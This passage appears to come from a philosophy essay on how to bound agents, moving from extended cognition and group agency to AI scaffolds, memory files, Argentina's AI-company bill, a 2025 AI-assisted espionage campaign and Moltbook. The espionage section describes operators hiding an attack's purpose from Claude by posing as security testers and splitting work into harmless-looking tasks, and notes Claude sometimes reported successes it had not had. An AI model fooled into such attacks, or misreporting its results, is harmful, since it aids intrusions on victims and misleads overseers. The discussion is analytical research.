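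Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as other people have beliefs that they aren't thinking about. They give four features that make the notebook a clear case:

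1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

They consider the fourth debatable, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

The chart has the first three features. The plotter uses it for every fix, has it close at hand, and trusts the printed coastline. Only part of the chart has the fourth, because the plotter drew and accepted the earlier fixes but surveyors supplied the coastline. The log doesn't clearly have the third, because the plotter uses the triangle to catch wrong bearings and nobody has to accept an entry just because the recorder wrote it down. But it would be strange to exclude the log from the team because the team checks it carefully.

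A bigger problem is that the conditions can attach a notebook to Otto only because he is already identified as the agent. On the ship, the agent could be the plotter, the navigator or the whole team. Clark and Chalmers also allow one person's beliefs to depend on another person, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite dishes. So if the plotter is the agent, the recorder might be part of the plotter's memory.

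### Connected to it, or part of it?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa describe the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, the mistake of treating one thing as part of another because the two are closely connected. For example, the nerve that makes a muscle contract is not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa think Clark makes this mistake, and that his reasoning implies a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician.

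They want a theory of what makes a process cognitive, but admit that psychology has no established one. They propose that cognition must involve *non-derived content*, meaning content that doesn't come from a social convention. The digits 045 mean north-east only because navigators agreed on a way of numbering directions. The log and the chart contain only marks of this kind, so under this proposal the thinking happens only in the sailors who read them.

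This may be right about thinking, but it doesn't show that the chart is outside the unit. *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition* (Shapiro, 2009) highlights Adams and Aizawa's distinction between an extended cognitive system and extended cognition. A system can have parts that don't do what the whole system does. For example, a thermostat gives off no heat but is still part of a heating system. Similarly, the chart could be part of a unit that pursues a goal, even though the chart has no thoughts about that goal.

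The warning about coupling applies to units too. The sailors couldn't work without the ship's electricity, the people who feed them or the surveyors who made the chart. If every useful connection made something part of the unit, the unit would include most of the Navy.

### Growth without limit

Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, shows how hard it is to stop this growth with Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Ludwig's example is Laura, who constantly looks up basic facts on Wikipedia with her phone and trusts what she finds. By the first three conditions, she already believes that Charles Darwin was born in 1809, because the year is in the first sentence of his article. By the same conditions, she believes millions of other dates and map coordinates that she has never seen. She doesn't count as believing that Darwin became secretary of a geological society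 in 1838, because she would have to search a long article to find it.

The fourth condition would prevent this, since Laura didn't put the facts there. Ludwig replies that the condition would also oddly imply that Otto had forgotten the museum's address if he replaced his notebook with a phone, even if he could then find the address faster than before.

Someone who accepts that Laura has all these beliefs could still use the conditions, but the conditions would be a poor boundary rule, because a navigation team with an internet connection would contain a large part of the internet.

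Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed cognition*, propose deciding what belongs to a cognitive process by how its elements work together, regardless of where they are. They say work materials become part of the system "from time to time", as a microscope does for a biologist. This explains why a chart on the table may be part of the team while one in a locked drawer is not. However, the lighthouse also helps the team work out the ship's position, and most people would want to leave it out of the team.

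### Cutting where the traffic is thin

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon suggested a way to identify a system's parts without considering their purpose. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. He imagined a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If temperatures vary at first, the cubicles in each room soon reach about the same temperature, while differences between rooms take much longer to disappear. Over a few hours, an observer can study each room almost as if it were isolated.

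An investigator could apply this to a group by counting messages. Suppose A and B exchange 10 messages a minute, C and D also exchange 10, and B and C exchange 1. There are seven ways to divide the four into two groups.

| Division | Messages a minute between the groups |
|---|---|
| A, B and C, D | 1 |
| A and B, C, D | 10 |
| D and A, B, C | 10 |
| B and A, C, D | 11 |
| C and A, B, D | 11 |
| A, D and B, C | 20 |
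| A, C and B, D | 21 |

The best place to cut is between the two pairs, because only 1 of the 21 messages passes between them. You can apply the rule without specifying a goal, choosing a core or listing the members, and a computer can apply a version of it to large networks.

Now suppose that A and B steer a ship while C and D watch the weather. C sends B nothing for ten hours, then sends "turn back", and the ship turns round. The members of each pair exchange messages with each other, 12,000 in total, but only one message passes between the pairs. The rule separates the pairs even more firmly than before, although that one message decided where the ship went. An investigator who studied only A and B would predict their behaviour well for ten hours and still be wrong about their destination.

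Simon might reply that a message with such a large effect is not a weak interaction. That is fair, but it means the investigator can't just count messages and has to find out what each one does. Simon and Albert Ando's 1961 theorem about systems with weakly interacting parts concerns linear systems, in which halving an influence halves its effect, and this isn't true of an order to turn back.

Some ships' navigation teams have a member of this kind, the *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and watches for mistakes. When there are few mistakes, the evaluator may say little, so a rule that counts messages could leave this person out. It could also leave out others whose rare decisions matter a great deal, such as a human who occasionally approves an AI instance's actions. The chart would score highly because the plotter works on it constantly. The rule might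 even put the plotter, the hoey and the chart in one unit and leave out the bearing-takers, because each of them reports only a number or two every three minutes.

Heavy traffic can also mislead, because two computers may signal to each other a thousand times a minute just to confirm that they are still switched on. Hutchins found, when he simulated communities of small neural networks, that more traffic doesn't always make a group better at its work.

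### Changing the part and changing the whole

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver describes how neuroscientists decide whether a brain region belongs to the mechanism for an activity such as finding one's way. They interfere with the region and see whether the activity suffers. They also have people or animals do the activity and see whether the region responds. If both effects occur, the region is a component of the mechanism. Craver calls this *mutual manipulability*. He meant it to identify which parts of a system matter for an activity, so it assumes the candidate is already a part in the ordinary sense. Other philosophers have since used it to ask whether tools belong to minds.

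It gives an attractive answer to the puzzle about the nerve. Stimulating the nerve makes the muscle contract. But if someone cuts the nerve and shocks the muscle directly, the muscle contracts with no signal travelling down the nerve. The influence runs one way, so the nerve is connected to the contraction without being part of it.

On the ship, the rule separates things that the other rules lump together:

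- **The log.** If someone alters an entry before the plotter hears it, the fix moves. If the navigator orders another fix, the log gets new entries. The log is in.
- **The lighthouse.** If someone moved it a hundred metres, the fix would be wrong. But ordering another fix does nothing to the lighthouse, so it is out.
- **The gyrocompass.** A fault in it would spoil every bearing, but it keeps running in the same way whether or not anyone takes a fix. It is out too, which is harder to accept.
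- **The chart.** Each fix adds pencil marks but leaves the printed coastline as it was. The marks are in and the coastline is out, the same division that Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition produced.

Clark and Chalmers point out that a person performs worse when someone takes away the external part. That is only half of Craver's test, and the lighthouse would pass that half too.

The main criticism is that nobody can carry out the other half as described. The team's activity consists of what its members and tools do. To change the activity, an experimenter has to change what at least some of them do, so the experimenter can't intervene separately on the whole and then observe the effects on the parts. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter made this argument in 2016, calling such interventions "fat-handed" because they affect the whole and its parts at once. When the navigator orders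 a fix, an ordinary chain of causes runs from one part to the next, as the bearing-takers receive the order and report to the recorder, who writes in the log.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich accepted much of this criticism in 2021. They now say, roughly, that a component lies on a causal path between what starts the activity and what results from it. The log still counts as a component because the order for a fix leads to a log entry, which leads to a position on the chart. The lighthouse still doesn't count, because no such path runs from the order through it. This version keeps the useful classifications and needs only ordinary experiments, so it seems the best of the rules for dealing with tools.

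But an investigator still has to name the activity and say when it begins and ends. The cook is outside the unit if the activity is "fixing the ship's position", but may be inside if it is "keeping the crew alert enough to fix the ship's position". Choosing "carrying out the attack" as the activity would gerrymander the unit, just as selecting every AI instance that helped with the attack would. Investigators can reduce this risk by choosing an activity they could have named before anyone suspected anything, such as "answering the operator's request".

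### Memory files, a search tool and a scaffold

An AI instance also works with tools and records, which might include a file of notes from earlier tasks, a web search tool and a *scaffold*, an ordinary program that passes text to the model, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. Miehling and colleagues put computers in the environment but count external services and computing resources among an agent's tools. This is workable if the boundary depends on how the instance uses a machine, but an inventory of equipment could list the same server both as a tool and as part of the environment.

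If the scaffold loads a memory file at the start of every task and the instance trusts it, the file has the first three features of Otto's notebook. It has the fourth only if the instance that reads the notes also wrote them, which is rare because each new task starts a new instance. The causal-path rule avoids this difficulty within a task, because the operator's request leads the instance to add notes that affect what it does later. But a note that the instance only reads is in the same position as the printed coastline. Counting messages is the least reliable guide. An instance might exchange 200 messages with the scaffold during a task and open the file only twice, yet a single line in the file, such as "never delete customer records", could decide the outcome.

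**The search tool.** Under the causal-path rule, the query, the search engine's work on it and the list of results are all inside the boundary, because the operator's request leads to the search and the results affect the answer. The web pages are outside, like the lighthouse, because they were there before the search and stay the same afterwards. This seems right, since an outsider could change a web page to mislead the instance, and an investigator would want to treat that as interference from the environment. If the instance instead had to count everything it could easily look up, it would be in Laura's position, with most of the web inside the boundary.

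Clark and Chalmers's conditions hardly apply to the scaffold, because it isn't mainly a store of information. The other two rules clearly place it in the unit, because it handles every exchange between the model and its tools, and a change to it can alter everything that follows. For example, if an engineer cuts its step limit from 100 to 10, an instance that would have finished a task may have to stop halfway. An evaluator who tested the model without its usual scaffold would be testing a different unit.

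Adams and Aizawa's requirement doesn't settle any of these cases, since philosophers disagree about whether even the model has non-derived content.

Whether a unit adapts can depend on whether its memory file counts as part of it. Suppose that on Monday an instance orders parts from supplier B, finds that B now delivers late, and records this in the file. On Tuesday, a new instance of the same model reads the file and orders from supplier A. If an experimenter erases the note, the new instance orders from B. A unit that includes both the model and the file has learned from Monday's mistake. If the unit is only the model, it has learned nothing, because the model is the same on both days and only the text it receives has changed.

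An investigator who follows one instance will miss this, because one instance makes the mistake and a different one avoids it. Similarly, Seifert and Hutchins point out that experienced sailors gradually leave a ship's navigation team and novices replace them, so the team has to keep training new members while it navigates. If ten instances use the same notes file, the file lies on the causal paths of ten tasks. It could belong to ten separate units, or it could be what joins the instances into one. The message board that OpenAI's agents used raises the same question on a larger scale.

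## A company: membership fixed by rules

An investigator can find out who formally runs a company from its records, without counting messages. In most countries a public register names the directors, and the company's own rules set out who may vote, who may sign contracts and how to replace people who leave. These records usually exist before anyone suspects the company of anything, so the investigator can't adjust them to suit the result of an agency test.

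Philosophers who believe that groups can be agents also often use companies as an example. Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the best-known version of this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that a group must be suitably organised to do what List requires of any agent: represent its surroundings, have goals and act on them.

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that group agents such as firms are real, and that talk of what a firm wants is more than a metaphor. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that seek profit, and political scientists often model the Cold War as a game between two states. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, List says, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in gravity. The pedestrians in a street don't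 qualify, because nobody explains anything by treating them as one agent. Workers on strike don't qualify either, because although they cooperate and may share an intention, the agents are still the individual workers.

Some philosophers call groups like companies *proper groups* and groups like the strikers *mere collectives*. A mere collective, such as a reading group, ends when its members leave for good, but a proper group can continue with new ones. The Roman Catholic Church, which List counts among the oldest surviving group agents, has replaced all its members many times. If a mere collective caused harm, persuading or punishing the people involved may be enough to prevent more. In a proper group, their successors may make the same decisions because the rules and incentives are still in place.

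A company's membership rules draw a boundary around what people do in their roles, not around their whole lives. For example, a driver's deliveries are part of what the company does, but the driver's trip to the beach is not. The same worker can also belong to the company on Monday and to a strike against it on Tuesday.

### A board that accepts what most directors reject

Suppose a company's three directors must decide whether to rewire a warehouse. They agree to do it if and only if the wiring is dangerous (*p*) and the company can afford new wiring (*q*).

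| Director | Dangerous (*p*)? | Affordable (*q*)? | Rewire (*p* and *q*)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes are inconsistent with one another, even though each director's own views are consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern among judges, and *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) generalises it as the *discursive dilemma*. If the board votes only on the conclusion, it leaves the warehouse as it is, even though a majority accepts each of the two reasons for rewiring it. If the board votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it rewires the warehouse against the judgment of two of the three directors.

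Pettit argues that groups with avowed purposes are bound to face this dilemma, and to resolve it by reasoning as a group. For example, if the board records in January that the wiring is dangerous and in February that the money is available, it can't vote against rewiring in March without contradicting that record or reopening an earlier decision. A supplier or a safety inspector could hardly deal with a board that did this regularly.

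Now suppose that Dev, who thinks the wiring is safe and the company can't afford to replace it, takes Carla's seat. The board still accepts *p* by two votes to one, but now rejects *q* by the same margin. A board that reasons from its premises will therefore not rewire the warehouse. Carla and Dev both oppose rewiring, so a survey of members' views on the conclusion alone would find no difference between the two boards. Membership determines what the board believes, so an investigator who counts the wrong person as a member can get that belief wrong even after interviewing everyone honestly.

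If each director is equally likely to accept or reject each premise, and all these judgments are independent, three directors will face the dilemma in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time. For a very large board, the figure approaches 25%. Real directors influence one another, so these figures show only that the dilemma isn't a rare anomaly.

Voting on premises also gives directors a reason to lie. Ben doesn't want to rewire the warehouse. If he lies and votes that the wiring is safe, only Ana will have voted that it is dangerous, and the board will drop the plan. Someone who knew the directors' honest opinions and the voting rule, but not what Ben wanted, would wrongly expect the board to approve the work. In this case, treating the directors as three agents predicts the outcome better than treating the board as one, which is a problem for an argument that relies on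 the group agent being indispensable.

List could reply that outsiders rarely know what each director wants, and that infighting isn't evidence against a group agent as long as social scientists still need to posit one to explain what the group does overall. That is reasonable for large firms, but it makes treating the firm as one agent seem more convenient than indispensable. Choosing a boundary requires only a weaker claim. Jørgensen and colleagues asked only whether a one-agent model correctly predicts the effects of the changes that somebody cares about. Such a model of a board can correctly predict the effects of a change in interest rates but fail to predict those of a bribe to Ben.

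### Promises as evidence

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a system is an agent: how it deals with its impersonal environment, as when a dog finds a way round a fence, and how it deals with other people. Both can help show that a human being is an agent, but Pettit holds that in practice only dealings with others can establish that a group is one. The group agents we recognise can therefore all make contracts and commitments.

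Suppose a salesperson promises a customer a machine by June and then resigns. If the machine still arrives in June, or the company apologises and pays for the delay, the customer has evidence of a commitment that outlasts the salesperson's intentions. Miller's class of exam-takers could not provide such evidence, because nobody could make an agreement with it. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency along these lines: the group pursues its purposes flexibly, its members go along with this, they authorise a voice to speak for the group, they construct that voice, and the group can commit itself.

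This kind of evidence suits companies better than secret groups. A price-fixing ring has good reason to avoid having a spokesperson and is unlikely to sign anything. AI instances present almost the opposite difficulty, because a language model can easily write "we promise to stop" whether or not any other instance will ever read the message. An investigator would have to check what the other instances do afterwards, and preferably what their replacements do too.

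Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how a group agent could begin. On Pettit's theory, a set of individuals becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how the set could undertake anything unless it were already an agent. Company law avoids this puzzle in practice, because the founders sign as individuals and the registrar then records a company. Informal groups have no equivalent step, so there may be no date from which a loose collection of people or AI instances counts as a unit, and no original list of members for an investigator to find.

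### What the register leaves out

One advantage of a legal boundary is that it is hard to manipulate after an incident, because anyone can check which names were on the register that day. Another is that it includes people who did nothing towards the suspected goal, whom an investigator starting from the outcome would tend to leave out.

A company can gerrymander its boundary much more easily in advance. If it plans something risky, it can set up a subsidiary with its own directors and put the project there. If the project goes wrong, the parent company is officially part of the subsidiary's environment.

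The law also provides several lists of people connected to a company, and the investigator has to choose between them. In British company law, a company's "members" are its shareholders, so a pensioner with ten shares is a member, while the chief engineer may not be. For an agency test, the directors and staff would usually be a better choice, but choosing them requires the investigator's own judgment as well as the law.

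The most serious weakness is that the people on the list may not be in control. Imagine a parcel firm whose only registered director, Edith, signs whatever her nephew puts in front of her. A parent company sets the profit target, freelance drivers deliver the parcels, and an AI system chooses the prices and routes. An experimenter could find out who matters by making one change at a time:

- If another obliging relative replaces Edith, nothing else changes.
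- If the nephew decides to expand, the firm opens a new depot.
- If the parent company raises the profit target, the AI system raises prices.
- If an engineer gives the AI system a different instruction, the prices and routes change, and Edith and her nephew may not notice for weeks.

The list of directors includes the one person who makes no difference, and the list of employees excludes the drivers, who do most of what customers pay for. The AI system is on neither list because the law treats it as equipment.

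Lawmakers know about some of these gaps. British law recognizes a *shadow director*, someone whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, which would probably include the nephew. But to apply the concept, a court has to investigate who actually steers the firm. This makes the boundary more accurate but loses much of the register's appeal, because nobody can look up a shadow director beforehand.

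### A board of AI instances

List suggested in 2021 that we can think of group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence, because people built organisations long before they built computers. In the October 2026 interview, Franklin and Rachman raised the reverse question of whether AI systems can form group agents. Franklin, who works on the safety of AI agents at Google DeepMind, asked List whether that year's incidents with AI systems were early signs of group agency or the work of collections of individual agents. List called the incidents scary and fascinating, then discussed pooling judgments, as in Miller's exam study. Under List's conditions, a swarm of AI instances is a group agent only if the swarm itself has representations and goals and a way to act on them, so strong joint performance isn't enough.

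The discursive dilemma shows how a swarm could seem to meet part of this requirement. Suppose three instances work for a security firm that attacks its clients' computers to find weaknesses. A scaffold asks each instance whether a server belongs to the client and whether the client has authorised an attack. If a majority says yes to each question, the attack begins. The instances answer as Ana, Ben and Carla did. The attack goes ahead, although two of the three would have refused if asked directly whether to attack. An evaluator who tested each instance separately on this case would find that most of them behave safely.

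But the scaffold here is a few lines of code that apply a fixed rule, like the one Miller used to count answers. It never checks whether the attacks go well. So a group that isn't an agent can still reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, and the dilemma alone is weak evidence for agency. The case for agency would be stronger if the system noticed that it was attacking the wrong server, changed its voting rule in response and kept the new rule after new instances replaced the old ones.

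Operators could give AI collectives something like a company's constitution, with a dated record of which instances may join, who approves their actions and how the system settles disagreements. Investigators would then have a boundary set before the events in question. Like a company register, though, the record could be incomplete, because an unlisted instance could use a copied password to act for the group.

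### Harm that nobody answers for

A *responsibility gap* arises when a company or an AI system causes harm and nobody can trace it to a particular person's act or omission. In the interview, List asks whether we should treat such cases like an avalanche, which is nobody's fault, or find a way to close the gap. For companies, the usual way is corporate liability, which lets a court make the company pay even if no employee or director is individually liable. Some countries also allow criminal charges against companies. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defends this practice, arguing that some groups are moral agents and that their responsibility doesn't reduce to that of their members.

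List's 2021 paper proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built the system to function as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take over liability for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer of liability can plausibly fill the gap only by relying on group responsibility that has some independent justification.

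The second objection seems right about blame but weaker about money. A car insurer pays for a crash without having done anything wrong, and the victim can still repair the car. A transfer agreement could work the same way for an AI system. Such an agreement also requires a boundary, because the insurer has to know which instances, tools and operators the policy covers.

### Argentina's companies without people

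On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to rewrite the country's company law, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill would create companies that AI agents or robots could run, with human shareholders optional. Such a company could sign contracts and hold assets. BusinessDay points out that the bill would legally recognize the company but not the AI system running it.

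The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood for AI companies would remove the accountable human and create a liability gap. Milei replied in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), that the greater the risk, the more useful it is to have a legal person with identifiable assets, because a victim can make a claim against those assets. He also thought that AI-run firms might be more cautious than human ones. Harari had described bankruptcy as the equivalent of death for an AI, and Milei argued that something facing death has more at stake than an executive facing prison.

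The argument about assets is sound within limits, since a company with $1,000 in the bank can't pay for $1 million of damage. The argument about caution depends on where the boundary is drawn. Bankruptcy ends the company, but the model that ran it could be running a thousand others. If the unit with the goals is the model together with an operator who owns all thousand, losing one company matters little to that unit. The register would then list a thousand agents, although an investigator might find only one.

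The bill also relied on people more than its publicity suggested. Its most autonomous format is a *decentralised autonomous organisation*, which keeps its records on a blockchain. According to The Next Web, even this format needs a human representative to sign when a person's signature is required, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original text didn't require a responsible person. Both accounts could be right, because founding a company or signing its documents doesn't necessarily mean overseeing its decisions.

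In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person. iProfesional reports that this could be a human being or a legal person, and that the final wording was still under discussion. In October, Franklin still described the government as considering the plan. If the final text lets a legal person fill the role, the responsible person for one AI-run company could be another company, and a claimant might have to follow a chain of registrations to reach a human being. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, titled *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, provides for identifying *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control a company. That would help with the hidden nephew, but it would help less if the owner had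 handed every decision to an AI system and no longer understood what the company was doing.

### Is this just the problem of many hands?

Political philosophers have long discussed the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to new AI systems is just this problem or the problem of collective agency. We either trace the harm to many individuals or accept that a collective can be responsible. If this is right, one could argue that the boundary question adds nothing to what ethicists already knew.

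Much of this is convincing as a point about blame. Most harms that involve AI also involve engineers, managers and customers who could have acted differently, and we shouldn't excuse them by inventing a group agent. But both options still require a boundary. We can't hold a collective responsible without knowing what it consists of. If we instead divide responsibility among many contributors, we need to know who they were, and the parcel firm's official list of directors doesn't identify them correctly. Some contributors may also be AI instances. If nobody can reasonably blame an instance, its share of the responsibility has to go to someone else or remain unassigned.

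Identifying a unit can help prevent mistakes as well as assign blame. Suppose the security firm's three instances attack a hospital's server by mistake. An operator who considers only individual contributions will try to train each instance to answer its two questions more accurately. If the operator looks at how the scaffold combines the answers, they can also make an easier change, which is to ask the instances whether to attack and stop when most say no.

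## Human operators behind AI agents: a hacking campaign and Moltbook

The operator of that security firm can rewrite the scaffold or stop an attack without touching the hospital's server. Including such a person inside the boundary can change which goal an investigator finds. In a hacking campaign in 2025, a few people directed AI instances that did most of the work. A few months later, thousands of AI accounts on a new social network, Moltbook, seemed to be forming a society, and many observers overlooked the people who owned them.

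### Four to six decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year. A group that Anthropic believes is Chinese and state-sponsored had used the company's AI model, Claude, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

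Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign. Its full report gives two examples. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, and in another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operators therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time in these stages.

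The operators did little of the work, but the rest of the campaign depended on their decisions. They chose the targets, approved each escalation and decided which data to take. They also had to check Claude's findings, because it sometimes reported successes it hadn't had. A boundary based on who does most of the work would give little reason to include them, and a rule that counts messages would probably leave them out too, as it might leave out the evaluator on a ship's bridge.

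The operators hid the purpose of the work from Claude by telling it that it was testing defences for a legitimate security company, and by giving each instance tasks that looked harmless on their own. An investigator who put only the instances inside the boundary might therefore conclude that the unit's goal was to complete security tests, when the goal of the unit that includes the operators is espionage.

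An experiment like Kenton and colleagues' distinguishes the AI instances alone from a unit that includes their operators. Suppose the sponsors obtained a company's secrets from another source and no longer needed to break in. The operators would move on to a different target, but the instances, which had been working on what they took to be a security test, would have no reason to stop. The instances may well count as a unit that pursued its assigned tasks, since they adapted to what they found in the victims' systems. But only a unit that includes the operators would adapt to changes in what the stolen information was worth.

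Anthropic calls this campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". That phrase is a reasonable description of who did most of the work, but it could mislead readers about whose goal the campaign served.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and machines can form a collective agent if their goals align, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable. The operators' and Claude's abilities clearly complemented each other. Their interaction was also stable, since Claude kept records that let the work continue over several days, even when one operator handed over to another. But the campaign probably fails the alignment condition, because the paper requires more than surface agreement between goals, and the Claude instances' work served the operators' goal only because the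 operators had lied about it.

The paper also discusses the objection, called *cognitive bloat*, that criteria like these can't distinguish a partner from a tool. One way to check is to repeat the agency test with the boundary around the operators alone, as with the person counting votes in Miller's class. The operators would pass without Claude, because they had a goal and changed their plans to suit it, though they would have needed far more time or staff. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that the goal belonged to the operators and Claude together.

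### Owners and accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most accounts ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw runs a language model at regular intervals, called *heartbeats*, and the model reads the forum and decides whether to post. Within days, accounts were debating their own consciousness, announcing a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, marvelled that they were "self-organizing".

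The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and people could post as agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's conclusion that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" and adds that this finding alone could undermine the mythos around Moltbook.

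However, the ratio of 88 agents per owner is weak evidence of how many accounts a typical owner was running, because most of those agents were unused registrations. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had ever posted by 2 February, which is not many more than the number of owners.

### Telling people from heartbeats

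In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate accounts that ran on their own from those that people steered. An account that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person who tells it to post at arbitrary times will make the intervals less regular. Li measured this regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

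An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its coefficient is 0.18. An account with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but a coefficient of 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear. Another 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had too few posts to classify.

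An irregular rhythm doesn't always mean that a person is involved. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examined the 100 most active accounts still running in March and classed 99 as irregular. But the typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and one account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions, a pace no human could keep up. The comparison with Li's analysis isn't exact, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and Li used only posts.

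Changes to Moltbook itself could also make an account's posting less regular. On 5 February, during the period Li studied, the site's instructions changed from one check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An account that posted at every check might have ten gaps of four hours before the change and forty gaps of half an hour after it. The coefficient of variation of those gaps is about 1.2, so Li's method would classify the account as human-influenced even if its owner never intervened.

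Li's main validation is a natural experiment. A security breach took the site offline for about two days, and the restart reset every account's login. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular rhythms, and attributes this to people having to log their accounts back in. But Li also writes that autonomous accounts didn't need people to do this and resumed before the human operators returned. The two explanations contradict each other, which weakens the validation considerably.

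Other methods give much lower figures. Luo and colleagues looked for signs such as long silences and little posting at night, and flagged 8.8% of 10,659 accounts as probably human-controlled. When they used Li's threshold of 1, they flagged 20.1%. The difference shows how much the result depends on which accounts a researcher includes, but it doesn't refute Li's 54.8%, because Luo's sample covers only the first week and includes many accounts with one or two posts.

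Some posts certainly came from software. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) reports that an account called Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too fast for a person to have typed it. A person could still have decided what the account should care about. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), human-written configuration files set the accounts' beliefs, topics and posting rules, although some owners gave their agents more freedom than others. An owner could write an opinion into such a file and let the heartbeat publish it every four hours.

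Posting rhythm is therefore evidence about what triggered a post, and only indirectly about whose goal it served. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) states that public traces alone can't show how much of the activity was prompted by humans and how much was autonomous. An investigator would also need the owners' files and private instructions.

### How the accounts came to look like a society

Some researchers left the owners out of their analysis. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop". In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) treat about 185,000 active accounts as a purely AI population and find that attention is spread among posts much as it is on human forums. Patterns like this can be real whoever is behind the accounts. But the accounts' convergence on a religion or a grievance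 doesn't show that the network has aims of its own.

Li traced six of the most famous themes to their earliest posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The talk of consciousness, the cryptocurrency promotion and the religion all started with irregular accounts. The religion's founding post included the line "63 Prophet seats remain", which Li thinks sounds like a human joke. Accounts often wrote about "my human", but Moltbook had suggested in its instructions that they share something they had "helped your human with today".

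Li also notes that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, and takes the drop as a sign that these posts depended on people. But promotional posts rose from about 20% to 28%, and Li attributes this to people too, because owners with something to sell came back fastest. Neither change is very strong evidence of human involvement if Li's reasoning can count both increases and decreases as evidence for it.

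The site's instructions better explain some of the apparent coordination. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63.4% of all posts went to a single community called "general". Every posting example in the instructions used "general", and the accounts copied it. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the instructions to tell accounts not to post just because some time had passed, and the number of posts per day fell by 48%.

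A few owners could also look like many separate participants. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in the early data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, though their comments were so varied that there may have been several operators. If the boundary includes only the accounts, they look like four members of the society who share an interest, but if it also includes the operator, there may be only one agent with four accounts.

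Accounts can agree because the same thing influenced them all, as with the two instances that received the same question. The owners and the site's instructions explain some of the agreement, which leaves less for a shared goal to explain. The accounts also had little back-and-forth with one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and that only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

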